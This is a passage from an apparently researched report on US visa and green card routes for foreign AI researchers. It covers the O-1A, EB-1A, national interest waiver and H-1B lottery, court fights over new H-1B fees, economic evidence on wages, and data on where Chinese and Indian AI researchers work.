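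That final judgement has become the main obstacle. Immigration lawyer Remzi Güvenç Kulen (2026), in *For Founders, the O-1A and EB-1A Question Is No Longer “Which One?”*, writes that this step mostly confirmed approvals until 2025, when officers began refusing people who had already met enough criteria, often because their achievements were too recent. This test is hard to pass in AI, because much of the field's most important work is recent and a researcher who finished a doctorate two years ago has only recent achievements.

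In January 2026, a federal court in Nebraska overturned such a refusal in *Mukherji v. Miller*. USCIS had accepted that the applicant met five of the ten criteria but still turned her down. The court held that the agency should have adopted its two-stage test through formal rulemaking, found no basis in the law for requiring recent acclaim, and ordered USCIS to approve the petition. USCIS appealed but dropped the appeal in June, so no higher court ruled on the case. Days later, the agency's own appeals office rejected the court's reasoning in another case. USCIS is therefore likely to keep applying the two-stage test, though applicants now have a better argument if they sue.

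Kulen says that founders used to choose between the O-1A visa and the EB-1A green card, but should now consider in what order to apply for them. A researcher can start work on an O-1A and keep collecting evidence for the EB-1A, since most of the same papers, reviews and letters count toward both.

The national interest waiver belongs to the next category down, EB-2, which requires a master's degree or higher, a bachelor's degree with five years of increasingly responsible experience, or "exceptional ability". Normally an EB-2 applicant needs an employer, but USCIS waives that if the applicant passes a test from a 2016 decision called *Matter of Dhanasar*:

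1. The proposed work has substantial merit and national importance.
2. The applicant is well placed to advance it.
3. On balance, the United States gains from waiving the job offer and the search for American workers.

The test is more about the work than about fame, so it often suits a researcher whose record isn't strong enough for the EB-1A. For example, someone who studies how to defend power grids against AI-assisted hacking could argue that the work matters nationally and use a doctorate and a few papers to show they can do it. Saying only "I work on AI" is a weak argument, because the applicant has to identify a particular project and explain who would benefit beyond one employer.

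### Why Indian and Chinese applicants wait

An approved petition gives the applicant a place in a queue. In 1990 Congress set the basic limit at 140,000 employment-based green cards a year and has never raised it, and only about half go to workers because their spouses and children also count toward the limit, according to Brookings' *How the Trump administration is eroding the immigrant talent pipeline* (2026). There is also a 7% limit for each country.

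The ceiling is based on country of birth, so an Indian-born researcher with a Canadian passport still counts as Indian. Applicants can use a spouse's country of birth instead. India gets about 9,800 places a year, the same as Iceland, which never uses them. Brookings estimates that nearly 1.2 million people are waiting, including family members, and about 627,000 of them were born in India. At 9,800 a year, the Indian queue would take 64 years to clear. It should move faster, because India can take places that other countries leave unused, and some people will give up or qualify another way.

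The State Department publishes the dates that each queue has reached every month. In October 2025 these were roughly:

| Place of birth | EB-1, including EB-1A | EB-2, including the national interest waiver |
|---|---|---|
| India | early 2022 | spring 2013 |
| China | late 2022 | spring 2021 |
| Most other countries | no queue | late 2023 |

These dates move unevenly and sometimes go backwards. They also show how long people at the front of the queue have waited, which may be a poor guide for someone joining now. An applicant who files a new petition keeps the date of an earlier approved one, even in a different category. It therefore makes sense for an Indian researcher to file for a national interest waiver early and try for the EB-1A a few years later, keeping the earlier date in the faster queue.

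Applicants who reach the front of the line can apply for the green card at a consulate abroad or from inside the United States, through adjustment of status. About three-quarters of new employment-based green cards have gone to people already in the country.

### A Chinese graduate with a doctorate

Lin, who was born in China, finishes a doctorate in machine learning at an American university in May 2027 and accepts a $340,000-a-year job at a San Francisco lab. She has written five papers and reviewed papers for two conferences.

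She starts work on OPT in July 2027, and the science extension lets her stay until July 2030. The lab enters her in the H-1B lottery in March 2028, where her salary gives her four entries and a chance of about 78%. If she loses, the lab enters her again in 2029 and, if she loses again, in 2030. If she wins only on the last attempt, the cap-gap rule covers her from July until October 2030. Her chance of losing all three is about 1%, or 11% if the pool grows back to the size DHS expected.

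The lab's lawyers prepare an O-1A petition at the same time, in case the government abolishes one of the other routes or makes it too expensive. They can argue that she meets three of the criteria through her papers, reviewing and pay, and they add letters about one of her methods, which two other companies now use. The lab must also state on the form whether it needs an export licence to share controlled technology with a Chinese citizen.

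Suppose Lin wins the first lottery and moves to an H-1B in October 2028. She then petitions for a national interest waiver. She waited because student visa holders are supposed to intend to go home, so a green card petition can make it harder to get a new visa if they travel abroad. H-1B workers can openly plan to stay. A year later, with more citations and two years of lab pay, she also files for the EB-1A and keeps the priority date from her first petition.

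If the waits stay at their October 2025 length, the waiver would get her a green card in about 2033 and the EB-1A in about 2031, both before her H-1B reaches its six-year limit in 2034. If she had been born in India, like Meera, the waiver alone could take until 2041. The approved petition would let her employer keep renewing the H-1B during that time, but if the lab laid her off, she could have about two months to find another sponsor.

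### An undergraduate who wants to leave

Rafael, a Brazilian, has finished three years of a four-year computer science degree in the United States. The same lab offers him $300,000 to start now. Tom, the American in the same position, did best by taking a year's leave. Rafael can't do that, because if he stops studying he generally loses his student status and usually has to leave the country within about two weeks, even if the university approves his withdrawal.

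If he leaves, he also loses three years of OPT, because he won't have the science degree it requires. He couldn't get an H-1B until he had about three years of specialised experience to replace the missing year of university, and that experience is hard to gain in the United States without permission to work there. The national interest waiver would require him to show exceptional ability without a degree, and the usual evidence for that includes ten years of experience or professional licences.

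The O-1A is the main way left, since it requires no degree. The lab's contract may meet the criterion for high pay. Rafael's paper at a major conference counts as a scholarly article, and the conference has asked him to review, so he may meet three criteria on paper. But an officer would probably ask why a 21-year-old with one paper is at the top of a field that includes Lin's professors. A programming contest medal would help a little, though officers tend to give less weight to prizes that only students can win. His case is much stronger if he wrote software that thousands of researchers use, or if his paper introduced a method that other labs adopted.

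A foreign student who leaves university before his O-1A is approved has to go home if the petition fails. He should therefore stay enrolled until USCIS approves the lab's petition. For an extra fee, USCIS will respond within about three weeks, so he would lose little time by waiting.

Finishing his degree gives him far more than it gave Tom. One more year of study gets him up to three years of work on OPT and at least three H-1B lotteries. On the 2026 odds for wage level IV, he would have about a 99% chance of winning one. He risks losing the offer before he graduates, but he can reduce that risk by working at the lab as part of his course. Some universities run placements that last two terms or more, and he will still have his OPT when he graduates if he does less than 12 months of full-time work.

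A lab with an office abroad can offer a worker another route. It can hire them in London, if Britain gives them a visa, and after a year apply to move them to San Francisco on an L-1, the visa for transfers within a company. The L-1 has no lottery or general degree requirement, but the worker must be a manager or have specialised knowledge of the company's own technology, which they might gain from a year of working on its models.

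## US limits on skilled immigration since 2025 and the arguments over them

Since September 2025 President Trump's administration has made several of these routes into American AI jobs more expensive or less certain. Federal courts have blocked the best-known measure, a $100,000 charge on some new H-1B workers, and employers don't currently have to pay it. Other large fees are still proposals. USCIS now approves only about a third of applications for the EB-1A, the green card for people of extraordinary ability. That change drew less attention than the H-1B charge, but it may be the one that matters most to AI researchers so far.

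### The $100,000 charge

On 19 September 2025, Trump issued a proclamation barring foreigners from entering the United States for an H-1B job unless the employer had paid $100,000. It was to take effect 36 hours later and last a year. A legal commentary on Mondaq noted that its wording was contradictory, and at first it seemed to cover every H-1B worker who crossed the border, including people returning from holiday. On 20 September, USCIS explained that it covered only petitions not yet filed.

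On 20 October USCIS narrowed the $100,000 charge again, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Employers had to pay only if the new worker was abroad without a valid H-1B, or was in the US but not eligible to change status. Lin's lab would have paid nothing extra to move her from OPT to an H-1B, but $100,000 to hire an equally good researcher from London. The government could waive the charge in the national interest, but USCIS said such waivers would be "extraordinarily rare" and required proof that no American was available.

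The main question in the lawsuits is whether the charge restricts entry or raises a tax. Federal law lets the president restrict the entry of foreigners whose admission would harm the country's interests. On 23 December 2025 Judge Beryl Howell, in Washington, DC, upheld the charge against a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities. She found that the charge rested on "a straightforward reading of congressional statutes", according to the law firm Miller Mayer's *District Court Rules Against Plaintiffs in $100,000 H-1B Fee Lawsuit* (2026).

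Two months later the Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs six to three, because a president needs explicit permission from Congress to raise revenue. The Chamber's lawyer told the appeals court that the H-1B charge fails for the same reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Ruling Undermines $100,000 Trump H-1B Fee, Chamber Says* (2026). The government's best answer is that the charge was meant to keep people out. Few employers had paid it by February 2026, and a measure that raises little money looks less like a tax.

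On 8 June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that the $100,000 H-1B charge was a tax Congress had never authorised. Sorokin also found that the agencies had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires them to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before enforcing it. The charge came back briefly, according to Whetstone's *Major Litigation Update*. Then on 24 July the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, refused to keep it in force during the government's appeal, as Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*.

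Trump extended the proclamation for another year on 18 September. Twelve days later Judge Haywood Gilliam, in California, blocked the agencies from enforcing either version. The Justice Action Center, which represents the plaintiffs, says Gilliam left the tax question open and ruled on procedural grounds, because the agencies had skipped public comment and had not considered alternatives or the harm to others. DHS has suspended the charge while the litigation continues.

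If only Gilliam's ruling survives, DHS could propose the charge again, take comments and try to impose it. If the higher courts agree with Sorokin that it is a tax, the president would need Congress to authorize it. In March 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington heard arguments in the Chamber's appeal against Howell's ruling. Two of its judges seemed uneasy with the claim that courts can't review the charge at all, according to Law360's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of Ameri, et al*. The American Institute of Physics' timeline, *Visa and immigration policy*, lists no decision from that court as of 23 November.

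### A fee on lottery winners

In August 2026 DHS proposed a separate fee of $103,265, which companies would pay for every worker who comes through the lottery, including graduates of American universities. Universities and non-profit research organisations would be exempt, whereas the first charge applied to universities but exempted workers already in the country. The new fee would not apply to renewals or changes of employer, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Another firm, Ogletree Deakins, says it could apply from 1 April 2027 if DHS adopts it and no court stops it.

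DHS has also changed its legal argument and now relies on its power to set fees that recover the cost of running the immigration system. It wants the fee to pay for its own work and related work at the departments of Justice, State and Labor. It expects to collect $8.8 billion a year, or $103,265 from each of 85,000 petitions. AIP calls this reading of the law novel. DHS has long used fees from some applicants to pay for others, such as asylum seekers, but never on this scale, so the courts will probably have to decide how much of the system one group of employers can be made to fund.

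A lab could afford the fee far more easily than most employers. Over the six years an H-1B can last, the fee averages about $17,200 a year. That equals 5% of the pay of a researcher earning $340,000, but 20% for someone earning $85,006, the average for H-1B workers at the lowest wage level in fiscal 2024.

The worker may not stay six years, though. In McKenzie (2026), *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee*, immigration lawyer Bo Cooper points out that an employer could pay the fee and then lose the employee, and that the proposal includes no refund if USCIS denies the petition. A new employer would not owe the fee, so a lab could let a startup pay the $103,265 and then hire the engineer away.

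The fee might help the labs in the lottery. If it cut the roughly 211,600 candidates entered in 2026 by more than about 60%, there would be fewer candidates than places (85,000), and a lab willing to pay would almost certainly get its researcher. Stuart Anderson of the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, doubts that DHS would receive 85,000 petitions and suspects the real aim is to stop employers using the H-1B.

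The OPT fees that DHS proposed in October would be additional. Fees for a science graduate who used all three years of OPT and then won the lottery would total $203,265, and colleges would owe the first $100,000. The total would be the same in Lin's case if both rules took effect before she graduated.

### The green card memo

On 21 May 2026 USCIS sent its officers a memo describing adjustment of status, the process for getting a green card without leaving the country, as an exceptional favour. Under the memo, applicants should normally go home and apply at a consulate. The agency's spokesperson, Zach Kahler, argued that Congress had meant students and temporary workers to leave when their stay ended (McKenzie, 2026, *USCIS Green Card Memo Creates Uncertainty*).

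After businesses and lawyers objected, Kahler told journalists that applicants who bring an "economic benefit" or serve the "national interest" would not have to leave. USCIS had not put those exceptions in writing by 29 May. DHS also promised that skilled professionals who had obeyed the law would see no "noticeable impact", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Green Card Policy Shuns Decades of Legal Immigration Norms* (2026).

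The memo remains in use, but officers are supposed to apply it case by case, according to Forum Together's *USCIS Memorandum on Adjustment of Status Within the United States*. Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government in the first week expected little change for H-1B workers beyond closer checks on whether they had kept to the terms of their visas. Mike Watkins, a lawyer and former USCIS supervisor, called the memo "mostly a scare tactic", but planned to spend more time explaining how a worker's absence would hurt the employer. These were predictions, and none of these sources includes a count of the skilled workers officers have since sent abroad. Most lab researchers are the kind of applicant officials said they would spare.

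An applicant who wasn't exempted could be stuck abroad for a long time. Forum Together says consular processing can take up to two years, and since February 2026 the State Department has paused it for nationals of 75 countries. Trump has also suspended entry for nationals of 39 countries, so a researcher from Iran, for example, might leave for an interview and be unable to return on any visa.

The law is ambiguous, and both sides have a case. The statute leaves adjustment to the official's discretion, which supports the memo. But Congress has since allowed H-1B workers to seek permanent residence openly while on a temporary visa, which makes little sense if it expected them to go home first. An older decision, *Matter of Arai*, also holds that officers should ordinarily approve an application when nothing counts against the applicant. Someone refused under the memo may find it hard to sue,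 because the Supreme Court limited review of such discretionary decisions in 2022, but a challenge to the memo as a whole has better prospects.

Separately, USCIS had frozen applications from nationals of the 39 countries. A federal court struck down that freeze in June 2026, and the administration appealed later that month, according to the law firm Jackson Hertogs.

### The fall in EB-1A approvals

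USCIS has made the EB-1A much harder to get without a new fee or rule. The approval rates below come from Espinoza Jaen, in *USCIS Releases Third Quarter Approval Data for Fiscal Year 2026*, published by the immigration law firm Manifest Law:

| Quarter | EB-1A | National interest waiver | O-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 74.7% | 62.7% | 94.4% |
| January–March 2025 | 72.7% | 67.3% | 94.6% |
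| April–June 2025 | 66.5% | 54.0% | 93.8% |
| July–September 2025 | 53.4% | 35.7% | 92.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 47.5% | 42.5% | 91.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 41.8% | 48.1% | 91.2% |
| April–June 2026 | 32.2% | 55.3% | 91.0% |

The EB-1A approval rate averaged about 67% in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, and then halved. Hindustan Times' *Visa category that paved Melania’s path to US citizenship sees ‘huge decline’* (2026) reports that a further fall is likely.

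The O-1A and the EB-1A share most of their criteria, yet the O-1 approval rate has stayed near 91% while the EB-1A rate has fallen sharply. Weaker EB-1A applicants may explain part of the difference. People can petition for themselves for an EB-1A, and businesses that coach applicants have probably brought in more people with thin records, whereas an American employer or agent must file an O-1 petition. The O-1 figures also include artists and film workers.

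Weaker applicants are unlikely to explain the whole fall. Even if officers had kept the same standard and every extra applicant had failed it, the number of decisions would have had to grow to 2.3 times its earlier level in 18 months to bring the rate down from 74.7% to 32.2%. The stricter final judgement that Kulen describes probably accounts for much of the rest.

Lin's plan to follow her national interest waiver with an EB-1A now looks much less certain, though a strong researcher should do better than the average applicant. A denial would hurt Meera more, because without an EB-1A she has to wait in the EB-2 queue, which for Indians was about nine years longer than the EB-1 queue in October 2025. Both can keep working on an H-1B or O-1A while they wait, so the fall in approvals does more to delay people's freedom to change jobs or start a company than to stop labs employing them.

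### The case for limits

Supporters of limits argue that the H-1B lets employers pay less than they would have to pay Americans. Trump made this argument in the proclamation, and some on the left make it too. Costa and Hira (2020), in *H-1B visas and prevailing wage levels*, found that 60% of the H-1B jobs approved by the Labor Department in 2019 were at the two lowest wage levels, whose minimums were below the local median for the occupation. H-1B workers also have less bargaining power, because losing the job can mean leaving the country.

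The wage figures show only the lowest pay the law allowed, and employers may pay more. H-1B workers are also often young, and young workers usually earn less than the median wherever they were born. Still, a programme that Congress created for specialised workers looks strange if most of its jobs are in the bottom half of the pay range.

The most vivid examples of abuse come from outsourcing firms, which hire large numbers of technology workers on H-1Bs and place them with clients, some of which then lay off their own staff. In 2015 Disney laid off about 250 technology workers in Florida, and some had to train their replacements, who included workers on H-1Bs. In the proclamation, Trump also complained about a software company that won approval for more than 5,000 H-1B workers in a year when it announced over 15,000 layoffs.

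A third argument is that easy access to trained foreigners gives companies little reason to train Americans. On this view, if companies had to compete for a smaller pool of workers, pay would rise, more students would choose the field, and employers would be more willing to hire beginners. Texas has applied this reasoning to its own universities. In January 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told public universities to stop sponsoring H-1B workers without permission from the state's workforce agency, and asked for evidence that they had first given qualified Texans a reasonable chance at the jobs.

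The argument that companies could train Americans instead is more convincing for programmers than for AI researchers. A company can train a capable graduate to maintain software within a year or two, but a doctorate takes five or six years, and labs are hiring for models they want to release next year. Restrictions on university hiring could also reduce the number of people who teach those Americans.

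Supporters of limits also worry about security. Trump argued in the proclamation that abuse of the H-1B weakens the country by discouraging Americans from careers in science. Others fear espionage. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, with stealing the company's AI secrets, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Such theft is a real danger for labs whose most valuable methods fit in a few files, but neither fee would do much to prevent it, because a spy's employer can pay like any other. Background checks and tighter limits on file access would do more.

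### The case for openness

Opponents of the limits say that American AI depends on people born elsewhere, and that startups will suffer most. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, said the $100,000 charge would "kneecap startups and bodyshops the same" (bodyshops are outsourcing firms of the kind described above) while barely affecting large companies. *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee could choke off startups’ access to AI talent* (Nolan, 2025) quoted him three days after the proclamation. Y Combinator has an obvious interest, but Tan's point about cost is sound. Meta could easily afford the charge, but it would take up a large part of a year's budget for a company of four people.

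There is some evidence that these hires matter to startups. Nolan reports that a 2020 working paper by Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner found that startups with better luck in the H-1B lottery were more likely to win funding from leading investors, obtain patents and go public. One extra skilled worker raised a startup's chance of going public within five years by 23% in relative terms. If two startups in 100 would have gone public anyway, one extra worker at each would raise that to about two and a half. That gain is valuable to investors, whose returns depend on rare successes, but modest for the typical startup.

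Limits can also push jobs abroad. Britta Glennon of the Wharton School found that each H-1B refusal led American multinationals to make 0.4 new hires in other countries, and 0.9 at the most international firms. These jobs were mainly in India, China and Canada. A large AI company with an office in London or Toronto can also hire there instead, as Meera's lab did.

Rival countries gain from such moves, and China has been encouraging them. In October 2025 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi complained to the administration about China's new K visa, which lets young science and technology graduates move there without a job offer. He worried that the United States was making entry harder while China was making it easier. Security is therefore an argument against the limits as well as for them, since a researcher whom the United States turns away may go to work for a competitor.

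### What economists have found about wages

Researchers can estimate the effect of an H-1B visa by comparing companies that won the lottery with companies that applied and lost, since later differences between them are mostly due to the visa. Comparing H-1B employers with other companies would mislead, because companies that want foreign workers are often growing anyway.

*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) compared firms that won and lost the H-1B visa lotteries for fiscal 2006 and 2007. Winners hired noticeably fewer other workers than losers did, so their total staff grew little if at all. There was also some evidence that winners had lower average pay and higher profits, and they did not patent significantly more. This is about the best evidence that supporters of limits have, although the "other workers" may include foreigners as well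 as Americans. The lotteries were also small, because they covered only applications that arrived on the last day before the visas ran out.

*The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2024) studied the first large lottery, held in 2007, and found more favourable effects. Companies that won grew more and were more likely to survive, and on balance they did not employ fewer American-born graduates. Some groups of existing staff did better than others. The larger lottery and detailed census records make this the stronger study of how winning affects a company's American employees.

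Neither study measures effects outside the companies. A winning company may take customers from a rival that then hires fewer people, or its success may create work for others nearby. *STEM Workers, H-1B Visas, and Productivity in US Cities* (Peri, Shih and Sparber, 2015) compared 219 American cities between 1990 and 2010. When foreign science and technology workers grew by one percentage point of a city's employment, the wages of American-born graduates rose by seven to eight percentage points more, and those of other Americans by three to four. These effects are very large. The study used where foreigners lived in 1980 to predict where they would settle later. This reduces the bias from foreigners moving to booming cities, but doesn't remove it if the cities where they lived in 1980 had other lasting advantages.

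Bound, Khanna and Morales (2017), in *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the US*, modelled the US economy with and without the immigration of the 1990s. Without it, American computer scientists would have earned 2.6% to 5.1% more in 2001, and 6.1% to 10.8% more Americans would have worked in the field. But Americans as a whole were better off with immigration, because technology became cheaper and other workers became more productive. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including how far immigrants speed up innovation.

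These findings are largely compatible, since Americans who do the same job as the newcomers can lose a little while most other people gain. None of the studies covers the AI boom, when a single researcher can affect a product used by a billion people, or the recent collapse in entry-level hiring.

### Where the sides part

Tan wants the government to stop the outsourcing firms, and Trump promised in the proclamation that companies could still hire "the best of the best". Trump has gone further in interviews, proposing automatic green cards for foreign graduates as a candidate in June 2024. He also supported letting foreign students stay on when he visited China in May 2026, the month of the green card memo. So there's less disagreement about star researchers than the fight over fees suggests.

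People disagree more about what employers do when they can't get a visa. Glennon estimates that, on average, employers hire four people abroad for every ten visas they are refused. Americans may get some of the other six jobs, or the work may not get done. Supporters of limits expect Americans to get the jobs, which is plausible for routine programming, where thousands of unemployed graduates could do the work. It is much less plausible for a lab looking for one of a few hundred people who have trained a very large model.

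They also disagree about whose losses count, and better data won't settle that. If a policy cuts American programmers' pay by 3% and makes everyone else slightly richer, an economist adding up the totals will call it a success, but the programmers may not. A government could tax some of the gains and spend the money on training, but the present fees don't do this. DHS would use the money from the new fee to run the immigration system.

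Beginners are the hardest case. The argument for limits is strongest for junior jobs, which have become scarce and where foreign graduates on $85,000 compete directly with American classmates. But some of those graduates will be senior researchers by 2035, and a country that admits people only once they are well known will have to compete for them with the places where they built their reputations. Higher pay thresholds would protect junior wages better than a flat fee, since they would stop companies using visas to hire cheaply. But they would also shut out foreign beginners and any startup that pays mostly in shares.

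## Where foreign AI researchers are going

The biggest shift is that more Chinese AI researchers are building their careers in China, and it began well before 2025. Both sides of the visa dispute assume that limits change who comes to the United States. Fourteen months after the $100,000 charge, fewer foreign students are applying and employers are entering fewer people in the H-1B lottery, but there is no sign that AI researchers are leaving in large numbers.

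### The foreign share of American AI

In 2023, 57% of computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates working in the United States were born abroad, as were 49% of those with master's degrees. These are National Science Board figures cited by the AAU, an association of research universities.

The share is a little higher among new doctorates. Temporary visa holders earned 62% of American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2023, according to the think tank ITIF (2024). The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which collects figures from university departments, shows that foreigners earned 64% of computer science doctorates in 2025 among graduates whose status was known (962 of 1,499). The departments didn't know the status of another 410 graduates.

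The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, published under President Biden, covers a wider range of subjects and found that non-citizens had earned more than half of AI-relevant doctorates every year since 2003. At bachelor's level they earned only 11% in 2022. Labs therefore choose mostly among Americans when they hire people straight from a first degree, and mostly among foreigners when they hire doctoral graduates.

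The best-known researchers are often foreign too. In June 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named 11 people joining the company's Superintelligence Lab. All of them were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Lawfare reports that immigrants helped found most of the leading American AI startups, though they make up about 14% of the population.

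AI workers are a tiny part of the H-1B programme. The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that nearly 1,000 H-1B recipients in 2024 worked in AI occupations, or 1.12% of approvals. The estimate excludes AI researchers at universities. Rules that governments write for programmers and outsourcing firms can therefore affect AI researchers almost by accident.

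### What the labs' visa filings show

OpenAI and Anthropic have filed more H-1B paperwork since the charge began, while most of the big technology companies have filed less. Business Today cites a Business Insider analysis of Labor Department data that compares January to March 2026 with the same months a year earlier. Anthropic's certified applications rose from 10 to 59, OpenAI's from 20 to 63 and the chipmaker Nvidia's from 641 to 765. Meta's fell by 3%, Microsoft's by 20%, Amazon's by 30% and Google's by 64%.

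Before an employer petitions USCIS for an H-1B, it must get the Labor Department to certify an application promising to pay the required wage. USCIS can still refuse the petition, so a certified application is not a visa. Employers also file these applications when they renew a worker's H-1B or hire someone who already has one from another company. Nvidia's 765 applications include ones for promoted and transferring employees, according to *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (Munis, 2026).

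Few of the forms filed from January to March can be for lottery winners, who start on 1 October, because an employer can't file more than six months before the job starts. The rise at the labs therefore probably comes mostly from hiring people who already had H-1Bs, some of them from the companies whose filings fell. A foreign engineer who moves from Google to Anthropic adds to Anthropic's count but not to the number of foreigners in the country.

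The labs' growth explains part of the increase. If Anthropic's filings had grown at the same rate as its research and engineering staff, about 152% a year, they would have gone from 10 to 25. On the same basis, OpenAI's would have gone from 20 to 39. Both companies filed more than that, but when the starting numbers are this low, a few dozen extra hires are a large percentage increase.

The $100,000 charge gave the labs little reason to hire fewer foreign researchers, because it rarely applied to their main source, doctoral graduates of American universities. Most of these graduates move from OPT to an H-1B without leaving the country, as Lin would, so their employers did not owe the charge. Labs could afford to pay it for researchers abroad. Raghu Shivakumar, a recruiter, told Business Insider that $100,000 was "a rounding error" compared with the cost of missing the right researcher.

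Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke favourably of the fee when Trump announced it, Munis writes, though Huang later admitted that it would have kept out his own family. Startups that couldn't pay it may have lost out. Munis cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond study that found that companies that won the H-1B lottery between 2020 and 2023 gained staff and revenue and were more likely to survive.

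The charge may also have contributed to the sharp fall in entries to the March 2026 lottery, though the totals don't show how much of the drop came from small companies. Justin Parsons, an immigration lawyer, told Business Insider that some employers sat out to see how the rules would work. Sneha Puri, an economist at the jobs site Indeed, suggested that companies may not bother to sponsor new graduates whose pay gives them poor odds. Puri's explanation is more convincing for graduates already in the country, because the charge didn't apply to most of them.

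### A study of 1.6 million AI workers

The most detailed study of where AI workers are moving is *Talent in, Talent out*, which the European think tank Interface published in April 2026. Interface used a language model to identify 1.6 million people in AI among 616 million professional profiles collected by Revelio Labs. It then compared a snapshot from April 2024 with one from September 2025.

Interface counts three kinds of AI worker: people in other jobs who have some knowledge of AI, software and data professionals, and the researchers and engineers who build deep learning systems. The third group is by far the closest to lab staff. In Germany it has just over 17,000 people, about one in seven of the country's AI workers, compared with about 75,000 software and data professionals and nearly 25,000 people in the first group.

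Interface's most noticed finding was that, for the first time in years, more AI workers were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way. It doesn't say how large the difference is, and the balance could have shifted without more people leaving the United States. For example, if 1,000 AI workers a year moved to Europe and the number moving to the United States fell from 1,200 to 900, Europe would have a net gain. Most of the people moving to Europe may also be Europeans returning home.

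Some evidence suggests that more people are leaving America. The share of US workers switching to a job abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. This is presumably a share of those who changed jobs, since far less than 6% of the workforce emigrated. The rise started four years before the new limits. The United States was also still gaining AI workers overall. In July 2025 the consultancy BCG (2025) estimated that it had gained 32,000 more foreign AI workers than it lost over three years, about 7% of a workforce of 488,000.

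Interface also found that people who took their degrees in China make up a smaller share of AI workers abroad than they did, while people who took them in India make up a larger one:

| Where they work | Trained in China, 2024 | Trained in China, 2025 | Trained in India, 2024 | Trained in India, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.6% | 7.7% | 15.6% | 19.0% |
| France | 6.2% | 4.5% | not given | lower |
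| Singapore | 15.3% | 10.8% | not given | not given |

The Chinese-trained share fell by 27% in both the United States and France, and by 29% in Singapore. Interface links the decline to American restrictions and to Beijing's efforts to bring researchers home, but American policy can't be the main reason, because the share fell about as much in the other two countries. The similar falls suggest either a stronger pull from China or a change in the data, such as fewer Chinese workers keeping public profiles.

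In the United States, the Indian gain made up for the Chinese loss. Together the two groups were 26.2% of AI workers in 2024 and 26.7% in 2025. Employers seem to have shifted from Chinese to Indian workers without relying less on foreigners, at least up to September 2025.

The study has large gaps, most of which Interface acknowledges. Its data barely cover China, so it can show Chinese-trained workers becoming scarcer elsewhere but can't show whether they went home. It treats the country where someone took a degree as their country of origin. The language model classified 80 of 100 test profiles correctly, and workers near the boundary between categories may switch by chance. Some of the changes also look too big to be real, such as the rise in Finland's share of home-trained AI workers from 50.2% to 59.1% in 17 months.

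The biggest problem with using the study to judge American policy is the period it covers. Biden was president for about half of that period, and the $100,000 charge came in its last month. Interface says the full effects will take years to appear.

### Chinese researchers who stay at home

*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the Carnegie Endowment, is the newest count of leading researchers. Published in September 2026, it found that 41% of researchers with papers accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025 worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022, the United States led China by 46% to 27%.

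The count is based on career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the website where they submit papers (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Ma and Yang used AI tools with human checks to trace more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors. Their sample is far larger than the one for 2022.

Most of China's gain comes from people who never leave. Ma and Yang treat the country of a researcher's first degree as their origin, as Interface does. On that measure 57% of the 2025 authors were Chinese, up from 46% in 2022, and a growing share of them work in China:

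| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 figure, from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), is less exact than the others because it comes from a sample of only 675 authors of all nationalities. A separate analysis by The Economist found the same trend, with nearly 70% staying in 2025, more than double the share in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

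The share staying in China rose by 20 percentage points in the three years to 2022 and by 12 in the next three. Authors submitted their 2025 papers in May, four months before the H-1B charge, so the new limits can explain very little of the rise.

The American share is shrinking, but the number of Chinese researchers in America may still be growing. About 20% of authors in 2022 had trained in China and worked elsewhere, compared with about 18% in 2025. But NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025, so their number almost certainly rose. Among researchers working in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points.

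Interface found that the Chinese-trained share in the United States was falling, but it studied a different group. Most of the AI workers it counted are software and data professionals, while the Carnegie Endowment counts people who write research papers. Chinese engineers may have become scarcer in ordinary American technology jobs while Chinese researchers became more common at the top of the field.

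The Carnegie figures probably understate the position of the American labs. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little at conferences, and Google, which ranked first in 2022, has since made it harder for its researchers to publish. Peking University and Tsinghua University now hold the top two places. Much of the research counted is academic, including papers by doctoral students, so a researcher who leaves Stanford for OpenAI and stops publishing drops out of the American total.

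Ma and Yang also report a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures are probably the number of researchers working in each country minus the number who took their first degree there, rather than the number who moved in 2025. In the sample of about 10,200 researchers, 34% work in the United States and 13% took their first degree there, a 21-point gap that equals roughly 2,140 people. A researcher who moved to America in 2010 would therefore count towards the gain as much as one who arrived last year.

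The number of AI experts moving to the United States is falling to a very low level, according to Stanford's annual AI report as described in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). A country can still have many foreign researchers for years after newcomers stop arriving.

### Chinese researchers who return

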